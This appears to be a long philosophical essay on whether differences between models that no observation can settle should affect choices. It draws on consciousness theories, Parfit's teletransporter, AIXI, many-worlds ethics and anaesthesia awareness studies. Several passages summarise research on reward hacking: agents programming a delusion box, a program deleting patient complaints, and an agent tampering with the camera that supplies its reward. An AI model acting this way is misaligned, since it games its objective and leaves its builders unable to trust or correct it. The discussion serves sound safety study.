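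Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, offers a proof that some of these theories, those whose predictions depend only on functional states, are also safe from substitutions. A functional state is defined by which state and which output follow from it for each input, so the two tollbooth circuits have the same functional states under different codes. A substitution for such a theory would leave every input and output unchanged. Ganesh argues that each state of the old system would then have a counterpart with the same role in the new one, so the theory would predict the same experience for both. But a substitution requires incompatible predictions, so there can't be one for such a theory.

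This works for the tollbooth, where the circuits match state by state. It is less convincing for theories that require a specific internal process, because Ganesh assumes that equal inputs and outputs guarantee equal functional states. A lookup table with a stored response to every possible input could match a person's behaviour, but it doesn't seem to broadcast anything. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, asks which behaviours would show that such a table contains a global workspace. If none would, a workspace theorist has to look inside the system, and substitutions become possible again. If behaviour is enough, the theory is hard to distinguish from behaviourism.

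Ganesh denies that these theories are unfalsifiable, arguing that an output doesn't reveal the functional state behind it. This is true of a single output, but on Ganesh's definition, the outputs for all possible inputs together determine the functional structure.

### The defence from first-person experience

Albantakis, who works on IIT, defends it differently. She and her colleagues accept that the twins exist. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, a recent statement of the theory, grants that an unconscious system could perform any behaviour of a conscious one. On this view, whether a system feels depends on its causal structure, not its behaviour.

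Albantakis argues that the unfolding argument leaves out the evidence healthy adults have when they check their reports against their own experience. The substituted system would have no experience to check against. She therefore wants to test theories on healthy adults and extend the one that explains most to other systems. IIT offers an explanation of why the cerebellum contributes nothing to experience despite having more neurons than the cortex, and of why consciousness fades in deep sleep. It also yields some risky predictions, such as that a change in the connections between neurons can alter experience even if their activity stays the same.

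In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply that IIT makes experience unable to affect anything measurable. They argue that IIT's supporters then can't trust even their own reports of experience, which are the foundation of the theory.

This goes too far. A recording can play the words "I'm in pain" when nothing is in pain, but a patient's complaint is still good evidence, because her words and her pain may depend on the same processes. But the defence can't settle the original disagreement, since IIT and global workspace theory might both fit everything healthy adults report and still differ about whether the feed-forward twin feels anything.

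*When philosophical nuance matters* points out that IIT and recurrent processing theory both allow non-biological systems to be conscious if they have the right abstract network structure, so both theories may be compatible with functionalism. If so, the two camps disagree partly about how finely to describe a function.

### Hoel's argument about language models

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2026) applies the substitution argument to systems like ChatGPT. The argument involves three systems that give the same output for every input: a language model with fixed connection strengths, a feed-forward network with a single hidden layer, and a lookup table.

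Hoel begins with the table, which contains only a list of inputs and outputs. A theory that counted the table as conscious could rely on nothing else, so no experiment could conflict with it. Hoel calls such theories trivial and assumes that they are false, which implies that the table is not conscious. A theory on which the language model is conscious must therefore rely on something that the model has and the table lacks, such as its many layers. But replacing the model with the simpler network, and then with the table, removes any such feature without changing the outputs. The theory's predictions therefore change even though the behavioural evidence stays the same. Hoel takes this mismatch to falsify the theory, and concludes that the language model is not conscious.

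The mismatch doesn't show that the theory is false. A theory on which many layers make a system conscious implies that the language model is conscious and the table is not. The mismatch arises because the table talks as well as the model does, so an observer who went by the outputs would infer that the table was conscious. But Hoel has already argued that it isn't. By his own account, the theory is right about the table and the observer is wrong, so the mismatch counts against judging consciousness by outputs.

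Hoel could reply that if outputs mislead us about the table, they are poor evidence about the language model too. He makes a similar point against people who would ignore the behaviour of all non-human systems and still call language models conscious. This is a good reason for doubt, but it is far from a disproof, since something can exist without leaving good evidence.

Hoel's critics have mostly attacked his assumptions. The blog post *Why "A Disproof of LLM Consciousness" fails* compares consciousness with computation. There may be no falsifiable, non-trivial theory of which systems compute, but nobody concludes from this that language models don't compute. Hoel concedes that without his assumption about trivial theories, he could claim only that no scientifically informative theory counts these models as conscious.

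In an earlier post, *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?*, the same blogger objects that the argument assumes two philosophical positions are false. One is illusionism, roughly the view that nothing is left to explain once we have explained why people report being conscious. The other is interactionist dualism, the view that a non-physical mind changes what happens in the brain. A commenter, apparently Hoel, replies that both positions are extreme and that language models would not be conscious under either. Illusionism seems to help Hoel less than this reply suggests, because the blogger, who is sympathetic to illusionism, would take something like functional consciousness in a computer as a reason to care about the computer.

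*Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* objects on more practical grounds that nobody could ever build the table. With 50,000 possible words or word fragments and inputs 1,000 fragments long, it would need about 10^4,699 rows, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. This matters if substitutes must be buildable. Kleiner and Hoel require only that a test be possible in principle, and it isn't obvious that a table this large meets even that standard.

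Hoel says his argument doesn't rule out consciousness in people, because people learn all the time. If someone is asked the same question on two days, the first conversation may change the second answer, which a fixed table can't imitate. A chatbot seems to remember a conversation only because its software feeds the whole transcript back in with each new message. One could give the table a person's whole history in the same way, but Hoel objects that this changes the inputs, so the table is no longer a true substitute. However, a sealed box containing the table and a growing log would behave just like a learner, and Hoel would have to explain why writing in the log doesn't count as learning. He does not claim that continual learning is enough for consciousness, and his argument does not cover language models during training.

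None of these arguments gives a probability that a given machine feels something, and an agent weighing precautions for possibly sentient systems would want one.

### The teletransporter

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines travelling to Mars by machine. A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in his body and destroys the body. A second machine on Mars receives the record and builds an exact copy out of new matter. The man who steps out has Parfit's memories and plans, and even the cut on his upper lip from that morning's shave.

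On one model Parfit has travelled to Mars, and on another he died in the scanner and a replica has taken his place. Every record of the event is the same on both models, including what the man on Mars says, so a thousand more trips would not make either model more likely. First-person experience doesn't help either. The anaesthetised patient in model F at least knew about the pain while it lasted, but the man on Mars remembers pressing the button and waking up whichever model is true, and if Parfit died, he no longer exists to notice it.

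Parfit replies that the two models describe the same facts. On his view, a person's existence consists in a brain and body and a series of connected thoughts, experiences and physical events, and there is no further fact about whether the person survived. He compares persons to clubs. A club might stop meeting, and years later some of its members might start one with the same name and rules. Someone could know everything that happened and still have no answer to whether it is the same club or merely a similar one, yet they would not be ignorant of any fact. For Parfit, what matters in survival is the continuity of memory, intention and character, which the machine preserves.

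Parfit supports this with a series of imaginary operations. In the mildest, surgeons replace a few of his cells so that he becomes very slightly more like Greta Garbo. In the most drastic, they destroy all his cells and make a replica of Garbo. He would clearly survive the mildest operation but not the most drastic. If survival were a further fact that is always either present or absent, there would have to be a critical number of replaced cells at which he ceased to exist, even though the cases just above and below it would hardly differ. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

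Some philosophers believe that who survives is a further fact, beyond the facts about bodies, brains and memories. Richard Swinburne, who holds that each person has a soul, imagines a surgeon who will put the two halves of your brain into two different bodies, then torture one of the resulting people and reward the other. You would badly want to know which of them would be you, and it seems that the question must have an answer, even if no amount of information about brains and memories would reveal it. This intuition is strong, but it is weak evidence for a further fact, because bodies, brains and memories have always stayed together in ordinary life, so people would probably have the same intuition if there were no such fact.

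One can also reject Parfit's view of the machine without believing in souls. The philosopher Eric Olson holds that each of us is a living organism. The scanner destroys the organism, so on his view the traveller dies. The records leave out no relevant fact, and the dispute is about which of the recorded facts amounts to a death.

Even if Parfit is right that there is no further fact, someone who dreads the machine still faces a difficult choice of transport. When a robot has two models that number the blocks on a table differently, translating between them doesn't change how good any outcome is. But someone who fears being replaced values the two descriptions of the journey differently, so Parfit has to persuade her to care about something else. Critics have long worried that without a further fact, people may have no special reason to care about their own futures. Parfit thought that accepting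 this conclusion and rejecting it were both defensible.

### Probability that goes missing

The question of death also arises in the mathematics of prediction. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, weighs all computable hypotheses about its surroundings and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Some of the hypotheses are programs that at some point stop producing predictions, and no algorithm can weed them all out. As a result, the agent's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than one. If ν(x) is the probability of the history *x* so far, the missing probability is

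L(x) = ν(x) − Σ_a ν(xa)

where *xa* is the history *x* followed by one more observation *a*. For example, if the history so far has probability 0.8 and its two possible continuations have probability 0.3 each, then 0.2 is missing.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares two readings of this gap. On the first, the 0.2 is the probability that the agent dies, ending the history there. On the second, the history continues but the predictor doesn't specify how, and the 0.2 could belong to any of the continuations. The predictor then represents a credal set, a set of probability distributions with no grounds for choosing one over the others. The set contains every distribution that gives each event at least the probability the predictor gives it.

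In their example, an agent chooses between two actions at every step. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 earns a reward of 2, but half of the probability goes missing each time the agent takes it. A reward at step *t* is worth 2^(−t) times its face value, so later rewards count for less. An agent that always takes action 1 gets

Σ_t 2^(−t) · 1 = 1

If missing probability means death, an agent that always takes action 2 has only a 2^(−t) chance of collecting the reward at step *t*. The value is

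Σ_t 2^(−t) · 2^(−t) · 2 = 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3

The agent should therefore play safe.

For the ignorance reading, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value to probabilities that don't add up. For a non-negative utility function *u* it is

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db

With ordinary probabilities this is just the expected value of *u*. With missing probability, it is the lowest expected value that any distribution in the credal set gives, so it assumes the worst about whatever the predictor leaves open. In the example the worst is not very bad, because no reward is lower than 1. At step *t* the agent gets 2 with probability 2^(−t) and otherwise at least 1. Wyeth and Hutter note only that the value is higher than on the death reading. It works out as

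Σ_t 2^(−t) · [2 · 2^(−t) + 1 · (1 − 2^(−t))] = 1/3 + 1 = 4/3

This is more than 1, so the agent should now take action 2. The same predictor leads to opposite choices depending on whether the gap represents death or ignorance.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings agree when rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is possible. The worst continuation is then zero reward forever, which adds nothing, the same as death. More generally, for non-negative utilities, the readings agree if a history that ends has the same utility as its worst possible continuation.

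The readings differ when death is better or worse than that. Suppose every step costs the agent 1, action 2 again loses half the probability each time, and a step could cost as much as 2. Always taking action 1 is worth −1. On the death reading, always taking action 2 is worth −1/3 because death ends the costs, so the agent tries to die. On the ignorance reading, it is worth −5/3 because the missing probability might correspond to steps that cost 2, so the agent avoids action 2.

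If we subtract 1 from both rewards in the original example, they become 0 and 1, and both readings favour action 2, by 1/3 to 0. On the ignorance reading, the subtraction does not change the choice, because it lowers the value of both policies by the same amount. On the death reading, it reverses the choice, because the best action for an agent that might die depends on whether an ordinary step of life is worth having. The readings differ because, on the death reading, the zero point of the reward scale, which is often arbitrary, represents a judgement about how good it is to be alive.

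Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They also admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. One could instead rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, which would make always taking action 2 worth 2. Under suitable conditions, a program can approximate the Choquet version's values from below, which may be impossible on the death reading. This technical advantage isn't evidence about what happens to the agent.

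The agent can't easily find out by experiment either. If it takes action 2 and dies, it observes nothing, but if it survives, it can observe its reward. On the death reading, it had a one-half probability of surviving and would then always receive a reward of 2, so any other reward would rule that reading out. On the ignorance reading, it was certain to survive, and its probability of receiving a reward of 2 was somewhere from one half to one. A reward of 2 therefore favours the ignorance reading by at most two to one, and perhaps not at all.

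## The view that a difference no one can observe should not affect choice

The hospital's problem with the cheap drug goes away if only observable things count. Models N and F predict the same charts, so the hospital may treat them as one model, buy the cheap drug and save 5 units per operation. Some defend this view by arguing that models with the same predictions are one theory in two notations. Others would give an agent goals that refer only to what it observes. A more technical defence is that an agent can always average over the hidden facts, which turns even a goal about those facts into a goal about observations.

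### One theory in two notations

*Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* (Weatherall, 2018) asks how far two presentations can differ before they count as two theories. It starts with Newton's *Principia*, which did not become a new theory when Émilie du Châtelet translated it into French. Hans Reichenbach, Adolf Grünbaum and Wesley Salmon held that theories are the same if they apply to the same cases and always make the same predictions. Operationalists, who see a theory as only a tool for making predictions, would agree. So would verificationists, who hold that a statement has meaning only if someone could verify it by measurement or mathematical proof. For verificationists, theories that make the same testable claims also make the same meaningful claims, so the question of whether Newton's universe is at rest or drifting is meaningless.

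John Norton reaches a similar conclusion without this strict theory of meaning. Showing that two theories agree on all possible evidence requires translating every situation that one describes into the terms of the other. Norton thinks theories this closely related are either the same theory or one is clearly preferable, for instance because the other contains unnecessary structure. Physicists can describe electromagnetism, for example, with fields or with mathematical quantities called potentials. Many different potentials correspond to the same field, and physicists use them interchangeably. Which potential is the true one seems to make no difference to anyone's welfare.

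Most philosophers now think that equivalent theories must make the same predictions but that this isn't enough, according to *Respecting Boundaries* (2023). They have proposed several stricter criteria:

| Criterion | Two theories are equivalent if they make the same predictions and … | Proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical | their models, and the relations between the models, match up, ignoring differences that the theories themselves treat as unimportant | Halvorson, Weatherall |
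| Morita | each can define the other's terms, including terms for new kinds of object | Barrett, Halvorson |
| Definitional | each can define the other's terms, and with the definitions added they have the same consequences | Glymour |
| Interpretational | they make the same claims about the world | Coffey, Nguyen |

*Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?* (2024) ranks the first three criteria from weakest to strongest, in the order the table lists them. Logicians disagree about which criterion is right. *Morita Equivalence* (2015) argues that the definitional criterion is too strict and the categorical one too liberal.

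Models N and F pass even the definitional test. Let C(x) mean that *x* has an operation on the cheap drug. Let P_N(x) and P_F(x) mean that *x* feels pain, as N and F respectively use the word. According to N, nobody with C has P_N, and according to F, everybody with C has P_F. Now add two definitions:

P_F(x) if and only if P_N(x) or C(x)

P_N(x) if and only if P_F(x) and not C(x)

These translations convert each model into the other and back without changing any predictions. They do not reinterpret the word "pain" for patients without the cheap drug, so they are harder to dismiss than a simple swap of "pain" and "no pain". But they translate "this patient feels nothing" into "this patient is in agony".

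Lawrence Sklar objected to purely formal criteria because theories with the same mathematics can be about different things. For example, the mathematics that describes a pollen grain moving randomly in water can also describe share prices. A translation between theories has to preserve what their terms mean. People learn the word "pain" from cases in which they are awake and hurting, and N and F disagree about whether that same state occurs under the drug.

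A verificationist doesn't have to ignore the difference between N and F either. The isolated forearm test could tell them apart, and if F is true, the patient observes her own pain while it lasts. Verificationism applies only to models that agree on the result of every possible experiment. Among these, it works well for Newton's drifting universe but badly for the feed-forward copy of a brain, because if the copy suffers, that matters to the copy whether or not anyone else can find out.

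### Goals that refer only to observations

The second defence changes the utility function without changing what theories mean. AIXI, the idealised agent from the previous section, receives its reward as part of every observation and forms hypotheses about hidden causes only to predict its rewards.

Defining an agent's goal in terms of what it can observe has advantages. The goal keeps its meaning when the agent replaces its model of the world, because a reward of 1 is still a reward of 1. The agent can also tell how well it is doing and correct its mistakes. Similarly, a hospital that aims for fewer complaints has a clear goal however the neuroscience of pain develops, and staff who disagree about consciousness can agree on how many complaints there were.

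Even so, AIXI doesn't escape hidden facts entirely, because its choice can depend on whether missing probability stands for death or for ignorance.

### Averaging over what is hidden

An agent can also care about pain itself and still end up with a utility function that never mentions it. Its expected utility for an action *a* is

E[u | a] = Σ_o P(o | a) · Σ_z P(z | o, a) · u(o, z, a)

The inner sum is the average utility over the hidden states *z*, given what the agent did and saw. It depends only on *o* and *a*, so we can treat it as a new utility function:

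u′(o, a) = E[u | o, a]

Replacing *u* with *u′* doesn't change any of the agent's choices. Every agent that cares about hidden facts therefore behaves exactly like some agent that cares only about observations and actions, so it may seem pointless to insist that the hidden facts matter.

But u′ depends on the model used to calculate it. In the anaesthetic example, with *q* again the credence in F, its values are:

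| | Under N | Under F | At credence *q* in F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patient, cheap drug | 0 | −100 | −100*q* |
| Quiet patient, dearer drug | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Averaging only moves the disagreement into the utility function. The two neighbouring hospitals with credences of 4 and 6 per cent in F assign utilities of −4 and −6 to a quiet operation on the cheap drug, so they still buy different drugs. Anyone writing down u′ must first decide how likely F is, which averaging was supposed to make unnecessary.

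Averaging also throws away information. A hospital that gives F a probability of 5 per cent and counts a forgotten agony as −100 gets an average of −5, as does one that gives F a probability of 50 per cent and counts a forgotten agony as −10. If a new study then doubled the odds of F, the first hospital's average would fall to about −9.5 and the second's to about −6.7, so someone who knew only the original −5 would not know how to revise it.

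### Machines that supply the right observations

The best-known objection to caring only about observations comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You won't know you are in the tank. If only experiences matter, you should plug in whenever the machine offers better ones than your life does. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because they want to write the novel, not just to feel as if they had.

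People may refuse to enter the machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking people to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. In some versions, about half wanted to stay. This weakens Nozick's evidence, but the other half were willing to give up the only life they knew for a real one, which is hard to explain if they cared only about their experiences.

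In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau added a similar machine to the mathematics of AIXI. Their agents have access to a delusion box, a device they can program to alter their own observations. A reward-maximising agent programs the box to deliver the maximum reward for ever. An agent whose goal is a particular observation makes the box display it, and an agent whose goal is to predict its observations correctly makes them easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. A goal about observations therefore doesn't have to end in delusion, but this exception is little help to a hospital, because its purpose is to treat patients rather than to learn as much as possible.

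A program that runs the hospital and aims for charts without complaints could delete the complaints. The averaged function u′ does better because it takes actions into account. After the program has deleted the complaints, a blank chart is no longer evidence that the patient was comfortable, so u′ gives it a lower value than a blank chart from which nothing was deleted. This protection depends on the model behind u′ correctly representing what deleting the complaints does.

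Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent could easily learn the wrong model. They imagine a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. In one model, the reward is the number on the box, so the agent can raise it only by improving the world. In the other, the reward is whatever number the camera sees. If nobody has ever interfered with the camera, both models fit all past rewards equally well.

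The two models are equivalent only in the weakest sense, because the agent can test which is true by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the second model is true, as it is in the example, the agent has found an easier way to earn reward. Its builders are worse off, because no reward they gave in the past could have taught it to care about the world rather than the camera. Peter de Blanc had similarly rejected goals defined on an agent's inputs, because builders care about changes in the world and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

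Cohen and colleagues' conclusion depends on assumptions about how the agent plans and how willing it is to experiment. But the example also shows why it is risky to treat models as interchangeable just because they have always predicted equally well. The agent's own actions may lead to situations where they no longer do.

### Many worlds as a test

The view looks more attractive when no experiment could tell two models apart, even if they imply different numbers of people. Quantum mechanics provides an example. The theory often describes a particle as a superposition, or combination, of states such as "spin up" and "spin down", yet a measurement always shows just one of them. On the many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, both results occur because the world divides into branches. After the measurement, one version of the physicist has seen "up" and another has seen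 "down". On the pilot-wave theory, particles always have definite positions and only one result occurs.

Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, says that physicists usually construct theories with hidden variables, such as the pilot-wave theory, to make the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics. By contrast, experiments can test theories in which the quantum state really collapses to one result, and have already ruled out many versions. Wallace, who defends many worlds, also argues that no existing rival reproduces more than a small part of quantum mechanics. The pilot-wave theory reproduces the part that covers slow particles in the absence of electromagnetic radiation. Within those limits, the pilot-wave theory and many worlds predict the same observations but disagree about whether there are other versions of us.

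Whether worlds branch seems at first to make an enormous difference to what we should do. The online essay *Ethics in Many Worlds* describes a case in which every world becomes ten worlds each day. You can book your partner five hours at a spa today or two hours in ten days' time. In a single world, today is clearly better. With branching, there will be ten billion versions of your partner in ten days, so the later booking yields 20 billion hours of pleasure. Counting only hours at the spa, a credence of one in six billion in this kind of branching would be enough to favour the later booking.

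In *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act In This One?*, an extract from a 2019 book, the physicist Sean Carroll describes an even odder consequence: if the universe contains more happiness than misery and every quantum measurement doubles the universe, the best thing anyone could do would be to build a machine that measures electrons all day. Carroll avoids this conclusion by multiplying each branch's utility by its weight. The weight is the square of a number called the amplitude, and physicists also use it as the probability of a result, according to the Born rule. If a universe with utility U splits into two similar branches with weight ½ each, the total is still ½U + ½U = U.

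### Why branching might change nothing

The weights give convenient answers, but why should anyone care about branches in proportion to them? David Deutsch proposed an answer in 1999, and Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, developed it into a theorem. Three of its axioms do most of the work:

- Branching indifference: an agent doesn't mind a measurement that splits her, so long as it doesn't change what any of her successors receive.
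- Diachronic consistency: if all her successors would prefer one follow-up act to another, she prefers it now.
- State supervenience: her preferences between acts depend only on the physical state they produce.

Suppose that, by the Born rule, measuring a particle is equally likely to give "up" or "down". Bet A pays a prize on "up", and bet B pays the same prize on "down". Each successor can then erase the record of the result and keep whatever she won. By branching indifference, the successors don't mind doing so, and by diachronic consistency, the agent doesn't mind now that they will. Once the records are gone, both bets lead to the same physical state, with the prize in branches that have half the total weight and no prize in the rest. By state supervenience, the agent must be indifferent between A and B.

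Now suppose a bet pays the prize in a branch of weight 2/3 and nothing in a branch of weight 1/3. The successor who wins could make another measurement that divides her branch into two of weight 1/3 each. This changes nobody's prize, so the agent is indifferent to it. But now there are three branches of equal weight, two of them with the prize. The bet is therefore worth the same as one that pays on two of three equally weighted results. Wallace extends this reasoning to other weights and proves that an agent who obeys all the axioms ranks acts by

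Σ_i w_i · u_i

where w_i is the total weight of the branches in which she gets reward *i*, and u_i is its utility. Someone who believes in a single world and treats the same weights as probabilities uses the same formula. If their utilities are also the same, the two will always choose alike.

Counting branches equally breaks these axioms. If a bet pays a prize worth *r* in one of two branches, counting makes the bet worth r/2. If the winner then makes a pointless measurement, two of three branches have the prize, and the bet is worth 2r/3. So the agent would want her successor to make a measurement that the successor has no reason to make. Wallace adds that the number of branches isn't well defined, because a description that contains 100 branches at one scale may contain 10,000 at a finer one. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) reports that branch counting has made a partial return since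 Simon Saunders proposed in 2021 to count only branches of equal amplitude, which makes the count agree with the weights.

### What the theorem leaves open

In *One world versus many*, Kent (2009) denies that rationality requires these axioms. An agent might judge each act by how things go for her worst-off successor, or for the one at the tenth percentile. She might also like the idea of one successor being a king and another a beggar, even though the beggar would rather be king. This preference violates diachronic consistency, but so do ordinary people whose values change over time. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) likewise concludes that the axioms aren't reasonable enough to bind every rational agent.

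Kent also objects that the weights are as vague as the branches, so a real agent could never form the complete ranking of acts that the theorem assumes. A branch of weight 10^−25 whose outcome is 10^30 units worse lowers the weighted total by 100,000, so an agent can't safely ignore low-weight branches. These difficulties are real, but not all of them are specific to many worlds. People who believe in one world don't have complete rankings either, and a tiny probability of an immense disaster can dominate their calculations in the same way.

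The philosopher Huw Price raises a more serious problem in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008). A shark bites off your right leg, and surgeons offer to grow a replacement. The operation carries a small risk to your other leg, but you accept. Then you learn that the surgeons will copy your whole body and give you the copy's leg, and your legless twin will wake up in the next ward. Most people would find this much worse than a risk to themselves. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, an ordinary risk looks rather like the second operation, because someone will certainly wake up without a leg. Price concludes that a new ontology gives people new things to care about, and that it isn't irrational to care about them.

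Suppose, with made-up numbers, that success has a weight of 90 per cent and is worth 10, while failure has a weight of 10 per cent and is worth −50. The total is 9 − 5 = 4, so you accept. After learning that every bad result really happens to somebody, you might decide that failure is worth −100. The total is then 9 − 10 = −1, so you refuse. You followed Wallace's formula both times, and no observation distinguishes the world in which you accept from the one in which you refuse.

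Wallace concedes that nothing in the theorem prevents people from changing their utilities when they come to believe in many worlds, though he feels no inclination to do so. The theorem therefore shows that branching gives no reason to change one's choices if one's utilities stay the same. Whether they should stay the same is an ethical question. Carroll gives the example of someone who cares only about equality. This person would run an experiment that will make everyone either much happier or slightly happier if only one of these outcomes can happen, but would object to the inequality between branches if both will happen. Carroll doesn't share this concern but accepts that it is coherent.

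One could also dispute that a person in a low-weight branch matters less, since, as *Ethics in Many Worlds* points out, her pain doesn't feel any fainter. A commenter on the essay answers that the weight is a way of counting her experience rather than a property of it, much as utilitarians multiply the value of an experience by the number of people who have it.

Even counting lives becomes doubtful when they are exact copies. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether running the same simulated life on many computers is worth many times as much as running it once, or about the same. If identical lives count only once, a measurement that changes nothing else adds no value until the copies begin to differ. In *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, Magnus Vinding suggests that branching may add nobody, because the worlds were there all along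 and only diverge. Wallace thinks there may be no fact about whether worlds split or were always distinct. If there isn't, the value of the later spa booking should not depend on which of these happens.

### When an unobservable difference drops out

Let V₁(a) and V₂(a) be the expected utility of act *a* according to two models that make the same predictions. The difference between the models leaves every ranking of acts unchanged if, for all available acts *a* and *b*,

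V₁(a) ≥ V₁(b) if and only if V₂(a) ≥ V₂(b)

An agent then doesn't need to know which model is true or even how likely each one is, because any weighted average of the two gives the same ranking. This is certain to hold if

V₂(a) = c·V₁(a) + d

for some positive number *c* and some number *d* that are the same for every act.

Rotating a model's axes satisfies this condition with c = 1 and d = 0, provided that the utilities are rotated too. So does switching between potentials for the same electromagnetic field. Similarly, the number of people killed by the drug in a drug trial does not affect the choice if a death caused counts as much as a life saved.

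Hidden facts that no act can influence usually just add the same constant *d* to the value of every option. If a model contains billions of happy people in a region we can never reach, someone who adds up everyone's welfare can ignore them when choosing. But someone who cares about average welfare can't, because to decide whether to have a child with a welfare of 5, she needs to know whether the average is above or below 5, and this may depend on the people out of reach.

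Branching doesn't change the ranking of acts if it multiplies the value of every act by the same factor *c*. In the spa example, it multiplies later pleasures by more than earlier ones, so the ranking can change. Weighting the branches makes *c* equal to 1 again for people who don't change their utilities.

None of these conditions depends on observation, so whether a difference can be observed doesn't determine whether it changes the ranking of the options. The cheap drug is better by 5 if N is true and worse by 95 if F is true, so the hospital can't ignore the difference. If the more expensive drug cost 101 units more instead of 5, the cheap drug would be better under both models. The hospital could then buy the cheap drug without determining what its patients feel, but it would still need a view on F to decide how much to spend on developing a less expensive alternative to the other drug.

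## The view that better data and stronger assumptions will single out one model

A hospital that needs a view on F can try to find out what its patients feel. Many statisticians and machine-learning researchers would treat hidden facts in general the same way. When two models predict the same data, these researchers conclude that they have the wrong kind of data or have assumed too little, and they look for an experiment or an extra assumption that separates the models. The theory of identifiability studies how far such experiments and assumptions can narrow down the possible models.

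### Asking the patient during the operation

The isolated forearm test can distinguish N from F when charts can't. An anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm to keep the paralysing drug out of it, then asks the patient to squeeze with that hand. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, credits the technique to Tunstall, who introduced it in the 1970s. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) call it the gold standard for monitoring "connected consciousness", meaning a patient's awareness of the outside world under anaesthesia.

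Some patients do squeeze. In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), Sanders, Gaskell and colleagues reported that 12 of 260 patients (4.6 per cent) responded just after doctors had put a breathing tube into their windpipes, and that 5 of the 12 signalled pain. Young adults respond more often. In *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (2023), Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues found that 37 of 338 patients aged 18 to 40 (11 per cent) responded. The rate was 13 per cent among women and 6 per cent among men. Patients given anaesthetic continuously until the doctors began to insert the tube had less than half the odds of responding.

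*During general anaesthesia 1 in 10 people may be conscious* (University of Sydney, 2022) reports that none of the young adults remembered the commands and only one clearly recalled the surgery. A hospital that relied on interviews afterwards would have found one case instead of the 37 that the forearm test found.

These studies cover real drugs and only a few minutes of each procedure, so they provide no evidence about the imaginary cheap drug. But suppose the cheap drug had produced the figures that Sanders and colleagues found, with about 1.9 per cent of patients (5 of 260) signalling pain. If those signals were sincere and nobody who failed to respond was in pain, between 1.9 and 4.6 per cent of patients were in pain. An operation that the patient feels counts as 100 units of harm, so the expected harm was between 1.9 and 4.6 units, less than the more expensive drug's extra cost of 5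 units. The cheap drug would be the better buy, though with only 260 patients the true response rate could easily be above 5 per cent. If the upper limit were the young adults' rate of 11 per cent, either drug could be the better buy. In both cases, the two neighbouring hospitals that started with credences of 4 and 6 per cent would finally have evidence that could bring them into agreement.

However, some of the squeezes were probably not answers to the command. Lennertz and colleagues also read out a nonsense statement, and while thirteen patients moved only after the command, four moved only after the nonsense. Pandit adds that patients in these tests hardly ever use the free hand to raise the alarm, even during surgery, but wait for a command. No anaesthetised patient without the paralysing drug has been reported to obey a command, and two trials with 300 such patients found no cases.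 Pandit suspects that paralysis itself rouses the brain, which sends a signal to move and receives no feedback that the limbs have moved. Pandit considers a lack of response more trustworthy than a squeeze, because a patient who does not respond to repeated commands is adequately anaesthetised.

That is also an assumption, since a patient might be in pain but too confused to follow an instruction. The forearm test separates N from F only for someone who accepts some link between squeezing and feeling. But accepting such a link is much easier than guessing from the patient's stillness and lack of memory.

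### Two hidden causes and a rotation

A program that learns from cameras and sensors may end up with hundreds of latent variables. Anyone who wants it to take pain into account has to find out which of them represents pain, and this is difficult even when there are only two.

Imagine a monitor on a hospital ward whose readings depend on a patient's pain, z₁, and the brightness of the room, z₂. Both are measured from their averages, are independent of each other and follow the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their joint density is

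p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

It depends only on the distance from the origin, so turning the axes leaves it unchanged. A turn of 45 degrees gives two new variables:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

These are again independent standard Gaussians. If the original model computes the readings as *x* = *g*(*z*), a rival model can start from *w*, convert it back to *z* and apply *g*. Both models then give every possible reading the same probability.

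Now the hospital tells a program to keep the first latent low, in the belief that it stands for pain. If the program has learned *w* instead of *z*, it is watching a mixture:

| Situation | Pain, z₁ | Brightness, z₂ | First latent of the rival model, w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pain, average light | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Average pain, bright light | 0 | 2 | 1.41 |
| High pain, dim light | 2 | −2 | 0 |

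The program rates a patient in great pain no worse than an ordinary patient in a bright room, and it can improve both ratings by dimming the lights. Rotating the model is harmless if the hospital rotates the utility function to match, but the hospital would have to know the angle, and every angle fits the readings equally well.

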